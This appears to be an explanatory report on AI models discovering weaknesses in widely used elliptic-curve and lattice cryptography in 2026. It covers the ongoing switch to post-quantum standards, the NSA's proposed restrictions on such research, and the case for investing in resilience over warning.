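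Cryptographers also call a method broken if an attack on it is much faster than it should be, even if the attack would still take too much computation for anyone to carry out. The best publicly known attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. The other two rows below are hypothetical.

| Steps the attack needs | Time at a billion billion steps a second |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>128</sup> | 11 trillion years |
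| 2<sup>100</sup> | 40,000 years |
| 2<sup>80</sup> | 14 days |

An attack in the middle row would be a historic discovery and no immediate threat, which would fit what both governments have said. But researchers often improve an attack once they know one exists, and an improvement could move it to the bottom row.

### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a network that others can watch. RSA makes this possible because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while working out the primes from the result takes far too long. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem that is also easy in one direction and hard in reverse. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems quickly, but nobody has built one large enough.

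Post-quantum methods run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that researchers believe even a quantum computer could not solve quickly. Many use lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. NIST invited proposals in 2016 and issued its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024.

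By December 2026 the switch was well under way but far from complete. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. That figure probably overstates the country's readiness, because much of the traffic is carried by a few large services that can update their software centrally, which a water company with old control equipment can't do.

Most official deadlines for switching to quantum-resistant cryptography are years away. Britain wants the highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030. In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Their most important systems have earlier deadlines of 2030 for the methods that set up secret keys and 2031 for digital signatures. National security systems also faced a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

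Keys come first because, the NSA warns, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, and the hospital needs 4 years to switch. If an attack becomes practical in 12 years, a spy who stored the traffic could read records sent in the last 2 years before the switch while they are still sensitive. If AI makes the attack practical in 8 years, even records sent today are at risk. In that case, switching sooner would reduce the damage but not prevent all of it.

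### Why the replacement was ready

Governments and companies had built the new standards to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the standards do not share the weaknesses that the AI models found, because the standards rest on different mathematics. NIST (2026) also said it remained confident in the standards, though Soghoian points out that NIST seemed to be referring only to the research Anthropic had published.

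In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes. The world was already replacing its old methods, he reasoned, and AI could test the new ones before everyone depended on them.

The day before, Anthropic had shown what such testing could do. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

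It was also partly luck that AI found a serious weakness in the old methods and not in the new standards. Anthropic's research of 30 November was a step towards the latter, describing a quantum attack on the type of lattice used in several NIST standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the attack would need vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which are themselves far beyond practical reach. The group was worried about the long term, because making the standards larger would increase their resistance to quantum attacks much more slowly than researchers had believed.

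In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the NSA's advice because the new algorithms are all relatively young. One answer is a hybrid, which combines two methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages this, and also wants NIST to standardise a wider range of designs. Organisations can also build systems that let them easily replace one method with another, which would help even if the next discovery affected the new standards. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* gives similar advice, on the grounds that cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to.

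### The NSA's proposed restrictions

According to Reuters' two unnamed sources, the NSA has shared proposed rules with AI companies. Under these rules, people in the industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency might see any significant finding first. The companies would also have to limit what their customers can do. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has reportedly paused its own research.

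Giving the government a first look at such work would turn the autumn's voluntary disclosures into a dependable channel, which governments mostly lacked in the earlier cases. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees the work and when. But the NSA breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may gain from keeping a weakness secret. The government has a process for weighing secrecy against disclosure when it discovers a security flaw. Soghoian considers the process tilted towards secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

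Restrictions could also slow defenders more than attackers. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies' experience supports her argument, since they found weaknesses separately within months. UK AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. Nobody has published a similar estimate for code-breaking, but if the gap is similarly short, others could have models capable of such discoveries during 2027, well before the official deadlines for the switch.

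### Warning and resilience

A government can prepare for surprises by testing models, which may give it warning, or by strengthening society's defences so that it depends less on warning. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for putting more into defences. They expect advanced AI to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. They favour a broad range of protections against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected of them. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also called for urgent investment in resilience, warning in *Cyber chief* that "tech on the cheap" had left organisations exposed to AI that can find longstanding weaknesses.

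The switch to post-quantum cryptography is a good example of what they have in mind. It protects a bank whether the attacker's method came from an American laboratory, a foreign one or a lone mathematician. It does not depend on developers handing over models or on testers asking the right questions. Most British traffic had this protection before the public learned of the new weaknesses.

However, this defence took years to build, and people started on it because they had a warning. Shor's result came 22 years before NIST invited proposals, and NIST then took eight years to produce its first standards. If NIST had started in autumn 2026 and worked at the same pace, the standards would have arrived in 2034. An emergency programme might have been quicker, but cryptographers come to trust a method by trying to break it for years, and a rushed standard would have missed much of that scrutiny.

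Shor's warning was also unusually clear, because he proved which methods a quantum computer would break. Most dangers from AI come without such a definite warning, and no government can afford to build every possible defence in advance. Testing models can help governments choose which defences to build. Rising scores on biology tests, for example, would strengthen the case for spending on vaccines early.

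Warning also matters after a defence exists, because people put off using it. Whitehouse complained that some organisations treated the deadlines as optional. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to switch, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. NIST also told organisations to speed up. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch costs more than a planned one and can take important systems down, so organisations that had already listed their equipment and tested replacements will benefit more from the same warning.

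Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since they also want better evidence about AI progress. The disagreement is mainly about how to divide the money, and this case supports spending more of it on defences. The new standards would have protected the people who adopted them even if Anthropic and OpenAI had kept quiet. Without the standards, the warning would have been far less useful, because people would have had nothing to switch to.

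The case is not evidence that government testing would have given the same warning. The developers found the weaknesses during their own testing, using unreleased models. The classified benchmark used in the voluntary American review measures hacking ability, and officials have not said whether it covers the mathematics of cryptography. Government testers would have needed to ask the right question early to make the same discoveries, and they would probably have needed a lot of computing time.

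The NSA may have been able to find the weaknesses, since it claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. Soghoian raises the possibility that it already knew of them and kept them secret in order to use them. Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which counts against this, but the NCSC had learned of it from the Americans. Only people with access to classified information could say for certain.
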